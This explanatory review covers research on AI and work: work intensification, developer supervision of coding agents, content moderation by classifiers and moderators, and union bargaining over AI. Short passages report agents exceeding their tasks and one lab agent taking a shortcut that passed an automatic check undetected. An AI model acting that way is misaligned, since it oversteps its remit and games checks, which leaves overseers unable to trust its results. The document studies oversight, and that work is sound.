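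The study also covers only one technology company, where people may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and the researchers describe it as work in progress. It had no comparison group, so something other than AI, such as a demanding customer or a hiring freeze, could have made everyone busier at the same time. The observations are good evidence that designers wrote code and that people prompted through lunch, because Ye was there to see such things, but the cycle is harder to establish. One way to test it would be to compare the deadlines managers set before and after their teams began using AI.

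Ye and Ranganathan recommend that companies adopt an "AI practice", which includes pausing before major decisions to hear a counterargument, handling non-urgent AI outputs in batches, and setting aside time to talk with colleagues. If their explanation is right, managers would also have to keep targets steady for a while, because a designer who pauses to reflect but still has 14 tasks to finish will have to make up the time later.

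### Studies that found no extra work

A much larger study found that AI reduced at least one kind of work. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. They randomly gave half of them Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and meetings, and tracked everyone's activity in those programs for about six months between September 2023 and October 2024.

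| Hours per week | Average before | Effect of getting access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Video meetings | 5.2 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Word documents | 1.6 | no significant change | no significant change |

The last column covers people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks. The researchers couldn't randomly assign regular use, so they attributed the whole effect of access to the people who became regular users because they had access. The two email figures imply that these people were about 36% of workers (1.3 / 3.6 ≈ 0.36). If occasional users also saved some time, the true saving for regular users was smaller than 3.6 hours. The 1.3-hour figure doesn't depend on whether occasional users saved time.

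Microsoft ran this trial of its own product, and its marketing team recruited the firms. The fall in email time is still hard to dismiss because assignment was random. The drop outside working hours is the opposite of what one would expect from Ye and Ranganathan's account.

Dillon and colleagues also conclude that workers did not take on new responsibilities, but their evidence for this is weaker. They infer it from finding no significant change in the time people spent in Word or the number of documents they completed. These figures would not show whether a designer had started writing code or had used ChatGPT through lunch.

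The trial also couldn't have detected much of the cycle that Ye and Ranganathan propose. The median worker had only one close colleague with Copilot, and people with access used it in 41% of weeks on average. A manager is unlikely to raise expectations for a whole team because one or two members answer their email faster. At the company Ye studied, staff had broad access to AI, and by 2025 the tools could do much more than summarize a meeting or draft a reply.

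In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to employment records through December 2024. They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and could rule out changes larger than 2%, which for hours is about 44 minutes in a 37-hour week. But workers also reported new tasks, including overseeing AI, so a job's tasks can change considerably while its recorded hours stay the same. Official records are also unlikely to capture work done during breaks, such as a prompt sent at lunch.

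By contrast, a more recent analysis of 9,140 knowledge workers by ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, found that AI users had workdays up to 90 minutes longer, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). But people with too much to do have more reason to use AI, so the long days may have come first. The figure also measures the time from the start to the end of the workday, including breaks, so a single prompt sent after dinner can increase it.

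None of these studies fully shows whether Dana's saved time becomes work for Marcus. A saving of 1.3 hours a week is about 5.6 hours a month, well above the average of 1.3 hours a month that desk workers lose to workslop. On those figures, AI saves more time than it wastes. But the savings figure comes from computer records of people with an early version of Copilot, and the loss figure comes from a survey that asked people to estimate their own lost time. Neither includes a senior colleague who checks an accountant's AI answers, or a programmer who corrects a designer's code. To find out, a company could give AI to some whole departments, chosen at random, and measure the hours of everyone who handles their work, including staff in departments without the tools.

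## How people supervise AI agents at work

An *AI agent* uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little direction along the way, so it can change files or data before anyone has read its work. A proposal drafted by a chatbot, by contrast, has no effect until somebody sends it. Most research on supervising agents is about programmers, who adopted them early.

Suppose Priya, a developer at an online shop, asks a coding agent to add a button that lets customers download their past orders. The agent reads the shop's code, edits nine files, installs a package that makes spreadsheets, runs some tests and reports that it has finished. Priya had to specify the task, decide what the agent could do without asking, and choose whether to watch it work. She now has to review the result, and she will be responsible if customers can download each other's orders.

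### Specifying the task

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 about tools such as GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Twelve worked for Microsoft, which sells Copilot and employed the researchers. Confidentiality agreements made developers at other companies reluctant to take part.

These developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, drafted plans with it, and split the work into pieces they could test separately. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. But they couldn't always tell in advance how much detail the agent needed. Priya, for example, might not think to write that customers may download only their own orders, because a colleague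 would take that for granted.

Planning was still important a year later. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched over video calls as 19 experienced developers worked on their own projects for about 40 minutes, mostly with Claude Code or Codex. The researchers also read 102 Reddit threads from May to August 2026, in which some developers said that a good plan let an agent run for days. The researchers chose the threads with the most discussion of supervision, so the people posting were probably unusually interested in it. Some of them kept a file of the agent's past mistakes to guide its later work. Priya could add a rule to such a file that every page showing orders must check who is asking.

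### Granting permission

Many agents stop to ask before they run a command or open a file. These requests matter because some actions leave no trace in the finished code. For example, an agent may produce the same code whether it tests on the live customer database or on invented customers.

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Most still had firm limits, and 62% said they would never let an agent have sensitive data.

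Developers who carefully review an AI agent's code don't necessarily give the same attention to its requests for approval to act. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, most of whom used Claude Code. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance.

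Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. These are self-reports, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished suspiciously fast.

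Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, explained 2%. One developer may forbid something that a colleague allows, so a company that wants to keep agents out of its customer database should block their access itself rather than rely on each developer to do it.

Rules set in advance help only if they forbid something. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. When people could write standing rules, they mostly told the agent to ask for approval, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

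### Watching or leaving

The developers in the 2025 interviews rarely watched an agent work. They usually gave it small tasks that took a minute or less, so they could wait for the result. By 2026 many tasks took longer, and Park and colleagues added a stage called "Wait" to an older model of how people supervise machines. One developer said they watched YouTube during this time, while some others started another agent, which is one way AI can intensify work.

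In Wu's survey, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer who glances at the output to check that the work is on track could easily miss a single command that opens the wrong database.

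### Reviewing the result

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used when they reviewed an agent's work. Each could let Priya miss a fault:

| Shortcut | What Priya sees | What she could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the plan | A sensible plan | The agent didn't follow it |
| Treat passing tests as proof | Every test passes | No test has one customer ask for another's orders |
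| Skim | Familiar file names and a clear summary | One missing check in nine files |
| Trust the agent on unfamiliar ground | A spreadsheet package she has never used | The package has a known security flaw |

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". Another developer approved every line himself because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. The researchers didn't inspect the code, so they couldn't tell from the interviews how many errors got through because of shortcuts in review.

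*Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on what people gain and lose by handing over more of the work. In April and May 2025, 20 students worked on programming problems, once with Copilot and once with OpenHands, an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7. They used Copilot regularly but had never used an agent. With the agent, 60% solved their problem, compared with 25% with Copilot. Those who succeeded spent 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 with Copilot.

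The time saved is less certain than the gain in correct answers. The estimate is based on about 12 successes with the agent and five with Copilot, and it excludes the time the agent spent working. With that time included, the agent took 27.9 minutes. Slightly more than half the students said they understood Copilot's output better, though this could be due to chance. One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. A 2026 agent would probably solve more of the problems, but a student who accepts a larger change may understand even less of it.

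*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025) reports on a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers and interviews with 53 of them. The company did the study in August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The staff used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to it. They preferred to delegate tasks that were easy to check.

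Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the answers weren't anonymous, so employees had reason to praise it. The low figure for full delegation is more believable because it doesn't help sell the product, although engineers may also want their employer to think they check everything. Some engineers worried about losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude, much as the hospital staff using RadPlan worried about their own skills. One security engineer had seen Claude propose something "really smart in the dangerous way", which a less experienced person might have accepted.

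### When there is too much to read

In Wu's survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce. A developer can read a sample instead. If her agents make 40 changes a week, one of which has a serious fault, and she reads ten at random, she has a one in four chance of reading the faulty one. She would do better to read every change that affects customer data, provided she can tell which ones do.

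She can also rely more on tests. Some of the developers on Reddit used hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points, for example to test the code after each edit. An agent may lose track of a written instruction during a long task, but as one developer put it, "a hook is code; it fires every time". But if the agent writes the tests from Priya's plan and the plan doesn't mention other people's orders, the tests probably won't cover them either.

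Other developers have agents check other agents' work. One used separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity, and another used models from different companies because each missed different faults. This makes sense statistically, because two reviewers that each miss 20% of faults will together miss 4% if their misses are unrelated, but 20% if they miss the same ones. None of these studies measured how many faults the reviewing agents caught.

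It is unclear how often people use another tool or agent to review an agent's work. In Salerno's survey, 39% of respondents did so, while 12% in Wu's relied on another AI tool to review code. The questions and samples differed, so the two figures don't show a trend.

### What people say and what logs record

Anthropic compared its employee survey with 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. The longest run of actions without human input in a transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and human messages per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1. This fits what employees said about handing over harder tasks. It is also consistent with their claim that they check the work, because the transcripts wouldn't necessarily show someone reading the code afterwards.

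Approval records are just as hard to interpret. According to figures cited by Salerno and colleagues, Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Compared with the 48% who say they read requests carefully, that rate suggests carelessness, but, like a low override rate, it could also mean that most requests were reasonable. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions in which experienced users both turned on automatic approval and interrupted the agent more often. These users may have moved from checking each step to stepping in when something looks wrong, which works only if they keep watching what the agent does.

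People can also fail to notice how their own work has changed. *Evolving with AI* (2026) compares two years of activity logs from 800 developers with 62 survey responses. AI users reported higher productivity and little other change, but the logs showed more editing and more switching between contexts. The study covers AI in code editors generally, so it is only indirect evidence about agents.

Researchers now have much larger public collections of agent logs. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions that developers chose to share, so it favors early adopters. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of sessions on the code-sharing site GitHub, including sessions that failed or whose code nobody adopted. Neither can show whether Priya read the nine files. Her employer could find out more if developers agreed in advance to have harmless faults planted in agents' work, and it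 then counted how many faults the developers caught.

### Outside software

There are still few field studies of agents in customer service, finance and public administration. The largest relevant study, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), is an experiment covering 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024. The company's AI could resolve some standard requests by itself, and the researchers examined how human intervention affected the service. To learn how workers recognized that a chat was going wrong, the researchers would need to observe or interview them.

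Some studies with "agent" in the title use the word in a different sense. *From Tool to Agent*, for example, counts automated loan systems as agents because of their role in the decision, whether or not they can carry out a multi-step task.

The most detailed fieldwork outside commercial software comes from a computational biology lab that was testing Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe an agent that had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The lab's method was to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly's speed was close to the group's average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

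This lab was evaluating agents, so its scientists had more reason than most users to check the agents' work. An accountant who asks an agent for a quarterly total might see a plausible number and accept it without checking further.

### What better models would change

Some of the 2025 findings depended on the models available at the time. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after 30 minutes to an hour, an agent began doing things he hadn't asked for. Newer agents can work for much longer, so developers may no longer need to split tasks into such small pieces. But longer tasks produce more work to review. Passi and Singh argue that reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people stop expecting failures when they rarely see them.

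Other findings depend mainly on the employer, because a better model doesn't give Priya more time to read code, and it doesn't settle who is responsible when two teams' agents change the same file. Passi and Singh recommend that organizations insist on access to the records they would need after an incident. Only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey said they logged or audited agents' actions. If a customer complains in June about a download from March, Priya's shop may have no record of what the agent did.

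## How people and classifiers moderate content together

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts may stay online. Nobody can read everything that people post on Facebook in a day, so large platforms split the work between software and human moderators, whom they often hire through contractors in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. The software chooses most of what moderators see, and platforms use the moderators' decisions to train its next version, so errors made by either can spread to the other.

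### From a post to a label

Suppose someone posts a photo with a caption. The platform's software first reduces the photo to a short code, a kind of fingerprint, and looks for the same code in a database of images that people have already judged illegal. If it finds a match, the platform can remove the photo without anyone looking at it again.

If there is no match, a *classifier*, a program that sorts items into categories, scores how likely the post is to break a rule. The platform decides what happens at each score. It might remove everything above 0.95, leave up everything below 0.6, and queue the rest for moderators. A language model can also do the scoring or review some of the queued posts.

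A moderator opens the post, compares it with the platform's written policy and picks a label, such as "hate speech" or "no violation". A quality analyst later rechecks a sample of her decisions. Engineers can then train the classifier on the labelled posts. *TAR on Social Media* (2021) describes systems that combine human reviewers with classifiers as a compromise between manual review, which is extremely expensive on a large network, and leaving everything to software.

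### Where to set the threshold

Because few posts break the rules, a classifier can judge the great majority of posts correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. In a hypothetical example, people publish 1,000,000 posts in a day, of which 5,000 break a rule. The classifier flags 90% of those 5,000 (4,500 posts) and mistakenly flags 1% of the other 995,000 (9,950 posts). Only 31% of the 14,450 flags are correct, and moderators need about 181 hours to review them all at 45 seconds each.

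The platform can flag fewer posts by raising the threshold, or more by lowering it. Suppose a high threshold catches 70% of violations with 0.2% false alarms, and a low one catches 97% with 3% false alarms:

| Threshold | Violations flagged | Violations missed | False alarms | Correct flags | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3,500 | 1,500 | 1,990 | 64% | 69 |
| Middle | 4,500 | 500 | 9,950 | 31% | 181 |
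| Low | 4,850 | 150 | 29,850 | 14% | 434 |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 350 more violations but takes 253 more hours of work, or about 43 minutes per extra violation. That may be worth it for threats of violence but not for spam, so a platform needs different thresholds for different rules.

Having moderators review flagged posts protects users from false alarms. If the platform automatically removed every post flagged at the middle threshold, it would take down 9,950 innocent posts a day. It could instead automatically remove only posts above the high threshold and send moderators those between the high and middle thresholds. The queue would shrink to 8,960 posts and 112 hours of review, but the platform would remove 1,990 innocent posts without a moderator reading them.

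The work would also change. Only 1,000 of those 8,960 posts break a rule, so a moderator would choose "no violation" about eight times out of nine. Someone who makes the same choice all morning may well make it for a post that does break a rule, much like Bainbridge's plant operators, who watch a display where almost nothing happens and can miss the rare fault.

### What moderators know

Sarah T. Roberts interviewed commercial moderators for *Behind the Screen* (2019) when few people outside the industry knew the job existed. The moderators saw a platform's problems early but had little influence over its rules. Roberts, Wood and Eadon write in *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* that platforms still depend on moderators to check that the models work and to step in when they fail.

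The rules can also be the problem. *Custodians of the Internet* (2018), Tarleton Gillespie's book on platform policy, discusses Facebook's removal of a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl running from a napalm attack. The photo broke Facebook's rule against images of naked children, but the company restored it in 2016 after a public outcry. If a moderator had left the photo up from the start, an analyst could have marked that decision as an error, even though Facebook eventually reached the same one.

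Minna Ruckenstein and Linda Turunen interviewed moderators in Finland for a 2020 article. The moderators saw their work as caring for a conversation, which is hard to do in a system that offers only "keep" or "delete". They wanted machines to support their judgment, and didn't object to automation as such. Such a supporting tool might show a moderator the whole argument around a comment, or the same user's last ten comments.

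Researchers studying the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, Ethiopia, asked seven experts to label 340 posts from X. The labeling took four months, and the experts needed to know local dialect and slang to recognize harmful posts, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms "failed to adequately moderate genocidal content" during Tigray war*. A moderator spending 45 seconds on each post would finish the same 340 in just over four hours, though the experts were doing research rather than routine moderation.

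The researchers also interviewed 15 moderators, some of whom had handled genocidal content. One of the researchers points out in Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* that adult content can usually be identified without the local expertise that genocidal content requires. A platform could therefore automate the removal of pornography quite safely and still need people who know what an insult means in a particular town.

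Academics chose the questions in most of these studies, but in the Data Workers' Inquiry, moderators and data annotators led research into their own workplaces. In her report for the project, Fasica Gebrekidan (2024) objects that the usual definition of content moderation covers what happens to posts but omits what happens to moderators. She links the job to mental health problems and drug dependency among African data workers.

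Moderators may tell a fellow moderator who is doing research things they would hide from a professor or a manager. But she is also likely to know more people who share her complaints than people who found the job tolerable. Outside researchers have trouble getting access to companies at all. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) drew on workshops with 33 moderation experts, nine of whom had been moderators. Only one of the 33 was known to be working for a major technology company at the time, partly because confidentiality agreements keep many employees from talking.

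### How a quality score shapes the labels

Suppose Selam moderates posts in Tigrinya, and one of them uses a word she knows is a slur for the people of a village. The word isn't on the policy's list of slurs, so under the policy the post should stay up. If she removes it, an analyst who goes by the list will mark her decision as an error. Her employer checks 40 of her decisions a week and expects 95% to be correct, which allows her two errors. She will probably leave up the next post she sees that uses the word.

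Selam's label, "no violation", then goes into the training data. If other moderators do the same, the classifier learns to treat the word as harmless, and posts that contain it no longer reach her queue. She can't correct the mistake because she never sees those posts, and her quality score still looks excellent.

The score has a problem with construct validity because it is supposed to show whether moderators make good decisions but measures whether they agree with an analyst's reading of the policy. The Tigray researchers' interviews suggest that this matters in practice. According to the summary of them in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026), quality analysts had more standing than moderators even when the moderators had the relevant knowledge.

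Tighanimine and colleagues worked with five people who had done moderation or related work for contractors in Kenya and Nigeria. The workers took part as co-researchers and used European data protection law to request their employment records. They said their employers had monitored their performance continuously but never told them their scores or how the scores were calculated. They felt torn between speed and accuracy, because choosing the wrong label counted against them. Bonuses worth up to 20% of monthly pay depended on targets that their contracts didn't state. One worker's annual review gave her a performance rating of 0 and a raise.

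Five people are too few to show how common this is. But an employer who hides the score also keeps the moderator from learning from it. She knows that someone is judging her labels, but not which ones she got wrong, so her safest choice is to follow the policy as literally as possible.

Platforms have good reasons to reward agreement with the policy. If every moderator followed her own sense of context, two people who posted the same sentence could get different results, and some moderators would favor their own side in a conflict. But a written policy doesn't resolve every disagreement. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) had Arabic speakers judge Facebook posts, many of them about Palestine, both by Facebook's written standards and by their own opinion. It found a clear gap between how Facebook moderated Arabic posts and what these users considered harmful.

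A platform could collect both judgments in everyday work. Selam would choose the label the policy requires, then tick a box if she thought that label was wrong for the post. The required labels would keep decisions consistent, and if many of the ticked posts contained the same slang word, the policy team would know to look it up. This would work only if the ticks didn't affect her score.

Moderators also disagree with each other. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analyzed 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 volunteer-moderated Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. The disputed cases often involved behavior such as trolling, where the user's intent is hard to judge.

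Paid moderators have more detailed rules, so they may disagree less. But suppose one in seven of their cases is also disputed, and that a moderator gets every undisputed case right and matches the analyst on half of the disputed ones. She would score 1 − (1/7 × 1/2), or about 93%, and miss a 95% target without making any mistake that all her colleagues would recognize. To reach the target, she would have to get better at predicting the analyst's decisions. If the training data contain only one label for each post, the classifier also has no information about which cases were disputed.

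The labels have another gap, because they come mostly from posts that the classifier flagged or users reported. To find violations that both missed, somebody has to read posts at random. At the middle threshold in the example, 500 of the 985,550 unflagged posts break a rule. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged posts would take 125 hours to review and turn up about five violations. Without some sampling, the platform can't know how many violations it misses, though a manager would understandably rather spend those hours on the queue.

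### What the work does to moderators

The best measurements of psychological harm come from Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*. They surveyed 166 moderators employed by contractors in India, the Philippines, Colombia and Mexico. They also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 people there who labelled data or did technical support. Trained interviewers assessed both Seattle groups for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and other conditions.

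| | International moderators | Seattle moderators | Seattle comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD, by clinical interview | Not assessed | 5% | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 48% | 42% | 31% |
| Moderate or severe physical symptoms, such as headaches | 69% | 89% | 50% |

Based on the questionnaire, five of the 19 Seattle moderators appeared to have PTSD, but the interviewers diagnosed only one. It would therefore be an overstatement to say that a quarter of moderators have PTSD. Still, the interviewers rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as much more severe on average than the comparison group's. The moderators were also about eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder, though with so few people the true ratio could be far from eight.

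The international moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material and reported about 13 unwanted memories of it in the previous two weeks. Moderators who spent more hours on it didn't have significantly worse PTSD or depression. Those who thought wellness was a lower priority at their workplace were more depressed, although depression can also make people see their workplace more negatively.

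That result doesn't show that exposure is harmless, because the analysis also adjusted for how many unwanted memories people had and how much the worst one distressed them. If watching more hours of violent videos causes more distressing memories, and those memories cause PTSD, then this adjustment hides much of the effect of the hours. People who coped badly may also have quit or moved to easier queues.

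Earlier surveys found that distress rose with exposure, according to Gauthier and colleagues. One of these surveys, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, got answers from 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at a single company, which makes it less likely that mainly unhappy moderators replied.

Studies of moderators can overstate or understate distress depending on how researchers find participants. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports on a questionnaire that the African Content Moderators Union helped write and sent through its network. Of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work, 54 reported high emotional stress and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. Most survey participants were former moderators, and a union's contacts probably include many people with grievances. Gauthier's international sample came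 through the contractors and included only people who were still doing the job after three months, so it probably leaves out some of the worst affected.

In the African survey, 42 of the 63 also complained of strict confidentiality agreements. In Gauthier's international sample, moderators who had talked about their job with fewer people had worse PTSD and depression. Talking may help, in which case contracts that forbid it are themselves harmful, or people who feel worse may withdraw from others. An employer could test this by letting some teams discuss their work with a partner or friend, without naming users, and tracking everyone's symptoms for a year.

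Moderators can protect themselves by caring less, but this may make them worse at the job. King's College London's *Uncovering the highly skilled emotional work of content moderators* (2025) describes a study of Care Opinion, a nonprofit website where British patients review their healthcare. Its moderators managed their reactions to distressing stories while staying engaged enough to protect vulnerable users. A moderator who has stopped reacting to such stories might approve a complaint about a hospital without noticing that its writer sounds suicidal.

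### Language models take over first review

Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It said the AI would take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content", while people would still design and evaluate the systems and make the highest-risk decisions.

Besides reduced exposure, Meta cites better detection and wider language coverage. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. A contractor can't easily hire someone for every language, so without AI, many users may have no reviewer at all.

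At Meta, language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review, and the company plans to have AI handle nine in ten for certain types of content by the end of 2026, according to Financial Times findings reported in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If AI handled nine in ten of the 14,450 flags in the example, moderators would have 18 hours of work instead of 181. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says the change should save billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason. TikTok is also moving to AI-first moderation and cutting moderators' jobs, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026).

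Some Meta employees describe the result as a mess. They told the Guardian that the AI often misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes posts it shouldn't (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

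Both accounts could be true, because the average can improve while results for one group get worse. Suppose 90% of decisions are about posts in English, where AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people, and 10% are about posts in other languages, where it makes 50% more. If people were equally accurate in both, the AI would make 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times as many mistakes as people, or 13% fewer. Meta could answer its critics by publishing the figure for each language. The figure also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. If analysts go by the written policy, they will count a model's decision to leave up Selam's slur as correct.

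A language model can read the policy as part of its instructions, so a company doesn't have to retrain it every time the rules change. If a policy team learns of a new slur in the morning, it can add the word to the instructions by the afternoon, while a classifier would normally need new labelled examples first. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing that giving a model the rules can't work on its own because moderation depends on context, time and intention, and AI "can only look backward". But somebody has to tell the team about a new slur, and Selam can't if she has lost her job or no longer sees such posts.

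### Who still sees the worst posts

Automation reduces moderators' exposure only if it takes over the disturbing posts. In the example with two thresholds, software removes 3,500 violations on its own and leaves 1,000 for people. Suppose the 3,500 are scams and the 1,000 are violent videos. When moderators reviewed everything, they saw the 1,000 videos in 181 hours, or between five and six an hour. Now they see the same 1,000 in 112 hours, or about nine an hour, so fewer people watch the videos, with less time between them. If the software removed the violent videos and left the scams, moderators would see no violent videos.

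Meta plans to automate the review of both graphic content and scams, so the effect on moderators will depend on how much of each its AI can handle. HIIG's *Inside content moderation* (2025) cites Roberts's work to claim that the cases left to people are often the most complex and distressing. Roberts's research is older than current language models, which may be much better at recognizing violence than the classifiers of 2019. Moderators who mostly review borderline political insults would have harder decisions to make than those who review violence, but would probably find the work less distressing.

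People will still have to review some of the worst material, though. Meta says people will continue to play a key role in reports to law enforcement, and somebody may have to look at a suspected image of child abuse before reporting it. About two-thirds of the international moderators in Gauthier's study already handled material showing physical or sexual abuse of children. If a small team handles all these reports, it will need much stricter limits on daily exposure than a large team that sees them occasionally.

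Automation also creates new jobs with similar risks. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares moderators with red-teamers, who try to make AI models produce harmful content so that developers can prevent it. Moderators review what users post, whereas red-teamers think of disturbing material themselves, get a model to generate it, and record how harmful it is. People who label training examples, for example by comparing a chatbot's answers, can see the same kind of material.

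People will also handle appeals against disabled accounts. Appeals are a good use of human judgment because the user can explain a joke or translate a word, but they catch only the mistakes that somebody contests. If one in ten of the 1,990 people with wrongly removed posts appealed, moderators would see 199 cases, and the platform would count the other 1,791 removals as successes unless it checked some of them at random. Meta's employees told the Guardian that users now find it harder to get a moderation mistake fixed, so appeals could fall even as mistakes increase.

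## How workers and unions negotiate AI deployment

A content moderator who thinks good decisions lower her quality score can tell her manager, who is free to ignore her. If a union or works council takes up the complaint, the employer may have to answer it. Few of the workshops and panels that researchers organize require an employer to respond.

### From notice to grievance

Suppose an insurance company wants call-center software that transcribes every call and uses AI to score how friendly the agent sounded. The agents' representatives first have to find out about it. They have the most influence before the company signs a contract, when it can still choose another product or leave out the scores. But they may hear about it only when the training invitations arrive, or not at all if the vendor adds scoring in an update to software the company already uses.

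Worker representatives need to know what the scoring software records, who sees the scores, and whether the scores affect bonuses or dismissals. A legal right to information helps, but managers may not know how the score works, and the vendor may call it a trade secret. Even with the documents, the representatives may need a paid expert to notice, for example, that the vendor tested the software only on native speakers.

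A company that consults workers can listen to their objections and then go ahead as planned, but a company that bargains with them has to seek an agreement. Workers get concessions mainly because they can make it expensive to go ahead without an agreement, through a strike, a court case or a refusal to sign. Staff who are easy to replace have less leverage.

The two sides then have to put any agreement into a written clause. "The company will use scores responsibly" is nearly impossible to enforce, whereas "no manager may see an individual agent's score" is fairly easy to check. Someone still has to check, perhaps by reading the software's access log every three months, and the company controls that log. An agent who finds her score quoted in her annual review can file a grievance, a formal complaint that may end up with an outside arbitrator, but if her manager uses the score without mentioning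 it, she has nothing to base a grievance on.

### What German law requires

Employees in Germany can elect a works council in any establishment with at least five permanent staff who can vote, under section 1 of the Works Constitution Act (2001). Section 87(1) no. 6 gives the council *co-determination* over technical devices "designed to monitor the behaviour or performance" of staff, in a translation by the law firm Luther. The employer can introduce or use such devices only if the council agrees. If they can't agree, an arbitration board decides, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*.

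Germany's Federal Labour Court has long held that a device counts as "designed to monitor" if it is suitable for monitoring, according to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?* (2021). The insurer therefore couldn't avoid co-determination by promising never to look at the scores.

Section 80(3) deals with the shortage of expertise. A works council can normally call in an expert only if it needs one, but when it has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats the need as established. The council and the employer still have to agree on details such as whom to hire and at what price.

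Other rights depend on what the AI does. For example, a tool that helps choose whom to lay off can trigger co-determination over selection guidelines under section 95, according to Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026). Article 26(7) of the EU's AI Act requires employers only to inform worker representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

### Call centers in Germany and Norway

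*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2022) compares how worker representatives at two similar telecommunications companies, each in a different country, responded to remote monitoring and to software that manages staff in the companies' contact centers.

The German works council negotiated a general framework instead of fighting over each product. Management had to consult the council before buying new technology and outline the digital changes it planned for the next two years. Management also agreed to use AI to improve working conditions while protecting privacy (Greco, 2023, *Research offers insight into AI protections for workers*). The two-year outline is probably the most useful term, because the council learns of plans while they can still change.

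In Norway, management introduced AI software that increased surveillance, along with video monitoring that could record workers' screens. The union couldn't reach a compromise, so it went to the country's Data Protection Authority, which ruled that the monitoring system broke the law. Management then resumed negotiations. Going to a regulator is slower and starts only after the harm is done, but Doellgast points out that Norway's data protection laws cover all workers, while many workers in Germany have a weak works council or no collective agreement.

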